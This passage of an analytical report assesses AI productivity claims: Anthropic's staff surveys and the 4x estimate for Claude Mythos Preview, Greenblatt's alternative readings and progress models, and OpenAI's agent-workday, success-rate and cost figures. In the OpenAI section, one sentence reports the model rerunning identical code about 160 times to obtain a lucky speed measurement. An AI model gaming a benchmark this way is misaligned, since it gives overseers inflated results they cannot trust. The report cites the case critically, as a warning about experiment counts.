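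Some gains may arrive late. In the GitHub study, the effect of supervised agents on releases grew gradually over the weeks after adoption, as expected if a release bundles months of work. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The economists attribute the rise mainly to better models rather than practice, so effects measured in late 2025 may understate those of today's tools.

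Developers may also spend the time they save on quality, which none of these counts would measure. Discussing an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish suggested that developers may be testing more, reviewing more thoroughly or repairing old code, but it did not measure how much time went into any of these. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Better tests today might mean fewer failures next year, but a company would need to track repair time and outages over several years to find out.

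## What AI companies report about their own staff

Staff at AI companies get the newest models first and use them heavily, so they may be the first to become 2x or 10x more productive. But they have reasons to think well of their employer's product, and outsiders can rarely check the companies' figures. Anthropic's figures come mostly from surveys, while OpenAI's come mostly from logs.

### Anthropic's staff in 2025

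In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 logs of staff using its coding agent. Anthropic (2025) reports that survey respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

The 50% is an increase in output, so the multiplier is 1.5x. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, makes this clear by offering answers such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The "2-3x increase" that Anthropic also reports compares this 50% gain with the 20% gain of the year before. The multiplier itself rose from 1.2x to 1.5x, so by their own estimates staff got only 25% more done than a year earlier.

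The highest answer available was "more than 100%", which 14% of respondents chose. Someone ten times as productive would have chosen the same answer as someone 2.1 times as productive, so the survey could not identify a 10x engineer. The average is also uncertain because the top answer has no upper limit. Counting it as 200% instead of 110% would raise the average gain by about 13 percentage points.

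Anthropic saw its pull request data as rough support for the 50% estimate. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But the two figures probably have different baselines. Staff estimated the whole effect of Claude, whereas the 67% compares Claude Code with engineers' earlier tools, which already included AI. If most of the adoption happened within the year that staff looked back on, the fair comparison is between 67% and 25%. That gap may exist because staff underestimated their gains, or because engineers gained more than the researchers who also answered. Engineers may also have submitted smaller changes, a familiar problem with counting pull requests.

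Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and experiments not worth doing by hand. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, this comes to about 16% of everything they did. If all of this extra work were worthless, and shares of work equaled shares of output, the 1.5x would shrink to 1.26x. But some of it was surely useful. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would usually have left alone, and some of those fixes may save time later.

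Some people also reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others used Claude to keep working on problems they would have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell what people did with any time they saved.

Half of the respondents to Anthropic's staff survey answered a post in an internal channel, and the other half answered direct messages that Anthropic sent to 207 people. AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic warns that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product.

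Anthropic acknowledges that developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gains. It suggests that its own staff may do better because they avoid giving Claude work that slowed METR's participants down, such as changes to large codebases they knew well. This is possible, but AI was optional for METR's participants too, and they still misjudged its effect.

### The 4x for Claude Mythos Preview

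Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, reports that staff estimated their productivity with the model at about 4x what it would be with no AI. That figure is the geometric mean of answers that varied widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24, so they had used the model for at most six weeks when they gave their estimates. The card identifies the respondents only as technical staff and does not give their number or the exact question.

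The card also describes a survey of 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of better tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not have those discussions this time.

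Anthropic wrote that it took the 4x figure seriously and that the figure matched its experience with the model, but it estimated that AI had sped up its overall research progress by less than 2x. Faster coding doesn't supply the computing power that researchers also need to test ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40x.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic thought a 4x uplift sped up progress. Suppose an uplift of U speeds up progress by a factor of U^k, where k is constant. If doubling the speed of progress takes a 40x uplift, then k is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. A 4x uplift would then speed up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3x. Anthropic didn't publish this result, and k may not be constant over so wide a range, but the calculation shows how a company can report a 4x uplift and still expect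 only modestly faster research.

Anthropic also checked several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

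The card also gives examples of work on which users lost time. One person asked the model for a technical tutorial, twice asked it to check the facts, and still found errors. A user who counts only the time the model took to write the tutorial would overestimate the gain.

Anthropic added details about the survey in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Staff thought Mythos Preview was much more likely to take over certain kinds of work within three months than to be capable of it already. Most did not expect it to replace an entry-level researcher by then. They thought it had a nearly even chance of handling ambiguous week-long tasks and would probably manage well-defined ones. These answers show what staff thought the model could do, but they can't be converted into a productivity multiplier.

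### Amodei's 15% to 20%

In a podcast interview released on February 13, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a "total factor speed up" of 15% to 20%. He said it had been about 5% six months earlier. A 20% speedup is 1.2x, far below 4x.

The difference is partly due to the model. Amodei gave the interview before staff had access to Mythos Preview, so the survey about Opus 4.6 is a better comparison. The median response was 2x, and the geometric mean must have been between 2.0x and 2.3x.

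The rest of the gap may come from the figures measuring different things. Amodei did not define "total factor speed up", but it probably refers to the company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power. If so, using the system card's k of 0.19, an uplift of 2.0x to 2.3x would speed up progress by 14% to 17%, close to Amodei's guess. The match may be luck, because both k and Amodei's figure are rough. Still, the calculation shows that a company's staff could be twice as productive while its research advances only 15% faster.

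Amdahl's law is another possible explanation. If AI doubled people's speed on 26% to 33% of their original work and left the rest unchanged, they would finish their original work as a whole 15% to 20% faster. Staff who were thinking only of the work they do with AI could then accurately report 2x.

### Four readings of "4x"

Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post that criticized Anthropic's figure as unclear, distinguishes four quantities that people might mean by it. The last column applies them to the earlier example of a developer who codes for half of an eight-hour day and whose coding becomes four times as fast:

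| Reading | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it? | 2x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many similar staff, without AI, would be as useful? | 2.2x, if coordination costs a tenth of output |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 2.5x |
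| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | 80%, if AI wrote all the code |

In the example, serial labour acceleration equals the uplift in value, because a developer who did everything twice as fast without AI would produce twice as much of both kinds of work. Parallel labour acceleration, which resembles METR's question about copies of a worker, is higher because workers in parallel have to spend time coordinating.

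Current work acceleration is the uplift on new tasks, so Cadillac tasks can inflate it. The share of work done by AI isn't a multiplier. The developer in the example produces 16 units of code and 4 of other work, so 80% of the output could be credited to AI. Someone who mistook this for an 80% time saving would calculate a gain of 5x, more than twice the gain in value.

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labour acceleration of 4x, and believed that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both, and about 1.3x for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Greenblatt based these guesses partly on using the models and talking to Anthropic employees. Like the survey's figures, they are judgements rather than measurements, but Greenblatt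 states what they refer to.

### From faster staff to faster AI progress

Greenblatt also estimated what 4x would mean for AI progress if Anthropic did intend serial labour acceleration. In this model, progress in algorithms speeds up by

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast.

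Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to using more computing power to train models. Faster staff speed up only the first part, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast. The exponents and the two-thirds share are Greenblatt's guesses. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and they change the result a lot:

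| Labour exponent | AI progress with 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09x | 3.7x |

All three values in the last column are well below the 40x implied by Anthropic's card. Anthropic may believe that progress depends much less on labour than Greenblatt thinks it does. Or the 4x in its survey may correspond to a much smaller serial labour acceleration, in which case Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

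With Greenblatt's preferred constants, his guess of 1.55x for Mythos Preview would mean about 18% faster AI progress (1.18x). That is within Amodei's range, although Amodei was speaking about earlier models. The 4x from Anthropic's survey becomes 1.3x with Anthropic's implied k, so the survey and Greenblatt differ much less on the pace of research than on "productivity".

### Objections to the 4x

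In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one reader argued that most employees could truthfully report 4x while a project hardly speeds up, because the slowest step still limits the project. Greenblatt agreed in principle but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap. Another reader noted that a company can move resources to the slowest step, though perhaps not as fast as new models arrive.

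People may also judge a new model by how much it speeds up the tasks that used to fill their day, and only later notice how much time the remaining tasks take. This would be a particular problem for the Mythos Preview survey, because respondents had little time to get used to the model.

Other readers distrusted the survey because of METR's first trial. One suggested that correcting for the error METR found would leave a gain of at most about 1.5x. Adding METR's error to the time in percentage points gives 1.56x, but multiplying the time by it gives 2.7x. The 1.56x figure happens to match Greenblatt's guess, but it shouldn't count as independent support.

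Anthropic's rapid releases are consistent with a large productivity gain, and one reader took them as outside evidence of one. But a company can also release more often because it has hired people or publishes smaller updates. Anthropic lists headcount, tools and computing power among the factors that determine its pace.

### How the questions differ

The staff surveys ask about different quantities and use different averages, so their results do not form a trend:

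| Respondents | What they estimated | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | How much more they got done in the same time | Not stated | 1.5x on average |
| Anthropic staff, on Opus 4.6 | "Productivity uplift" | Not stated | 2x median, 2.52x mean |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output on projects they would have worked on regardless | No AI | About 4x median |
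| Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview | "Productivity uplift" | No AI | About 4x geometric mean |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, early 2026 | Speed | No AI | 3x median |
| The same workers | Value | No AI | 1.4x to 2x median |

The March question excludes projects that people started only because of AI, but not extra charts or tests within a project, which could still inflate the answer. The term "productivity uplift" gives respondents even less guidance, and METR suspects that people commonly think of speed unless a question clearly asks about value.

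Greenblatt would rather ask a few employees who understand the different definitions than survey a representative sample. That would reduce misunderstandings, but people interested in AI forecasting may share assumptions about how fast AI is advancing. Questions about serial labour acceleration are hard to answer even when they are clear, because nobody has worked at a company where everyone thinks, talks and types four times as fast.

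### What OpenAI counts

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published in September. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not what they produced, although the news magazine Fortune (2026) reported it as more than three days of "research output" per human day.

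An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as a full agent-workday, and one that does a week's work in an hour counts as an eighth of one. An agent running around the clock adds up to three agent-workdays per day, so the organisation could reach about 3.1 if each researcher kept one running constantly, whether or not it did anything useful.

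Counts of text can mislead in the same way. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025. That doesn't imply a 50-fold increase in productivity, which would mean each researcher was doing about a year's work every week.

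OpenAI also reports that researchers contribute code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Experiment counts measure research more directly than token counts do, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown. More experiments don't necessarily produce more knowledge. The Mythos Preview card describes the model running about 160 further experiments on a program it had been asked to speed up, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

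OpenAI's data on requests for help may be more informative than its more obvious measures. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which they had moved. Several teams saw fewer people at their office hours, and one stopped holding them to spend more time improving its systems. Agents may therefore be saving time for the colleagues who used to answer questions, a benefit that researchers might leave out when estimating their own speedup.

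OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and does not convert them into a productivity multiplier. It warns that code, though easy to count, is hard to relate to research progress. It expects the overall pace of research to rise less than the individual metrics, because as agents take over more work, the tasks they can't do will fill more of researchers' time and limit progress.

### When agents finish 46% of the tasks

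OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

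A success rate is not a multiplier, but it can help estimate one. Let p be the share of tasks that agents finish unaided. Let c be the time a person spends instructing the agent and checking its work, as a share of the time the task would take by hand. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the speedup is

1 ÷ (1 − p + c).

Suppose each task would take three hours by hand and needs 15 minutes of instructions and checking when AI is used. The speedup is then 1.17x at March's success rate and 1.60x at October's. It is 3.4x for monitoring training runs, where the success rate is 79%, and 1.2x for the inference code, where the success rate is 25%. If instructions and checking took 45 minutes per task, there would be no speedup for the inference code.

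These figures are probably too low for researchers who can fix a failed attempt with a short correction. In its September post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that succeeds after a five-minute correction saves nearly as much time as one that succeeds alone, but its success isn't counted in the 46%.

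Researchers also decide what to delegate, and they are likely to choose work that they expect agents to do well, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. As agents improve, researchers may delegate harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents save more time. The success rate on delegated tasks also provides little evidence about the parts of the job that people keep. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

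### What the agents cost

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the November post, compared with just over $600 in mid-August. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use was recently doubling about once a month. The heaviest use reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

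At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier, a developer costs about $714 per working day. A developer who uses $2,400 of AI a day would have to produce 4.4 times as much as without AI to keep output per dollar the same. OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If a researcher cost $4,000 a day and the AI cost OpenAI half its list price, the researcher would only have to produce 1.3 times as much to break even.

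The spending does not show that researchers have reached either figure. They don't pay for the AI themselves, so they have reason to run an agent whenever it might save them effort, even if the result is worth less to OpenAI than the computing power it uses.
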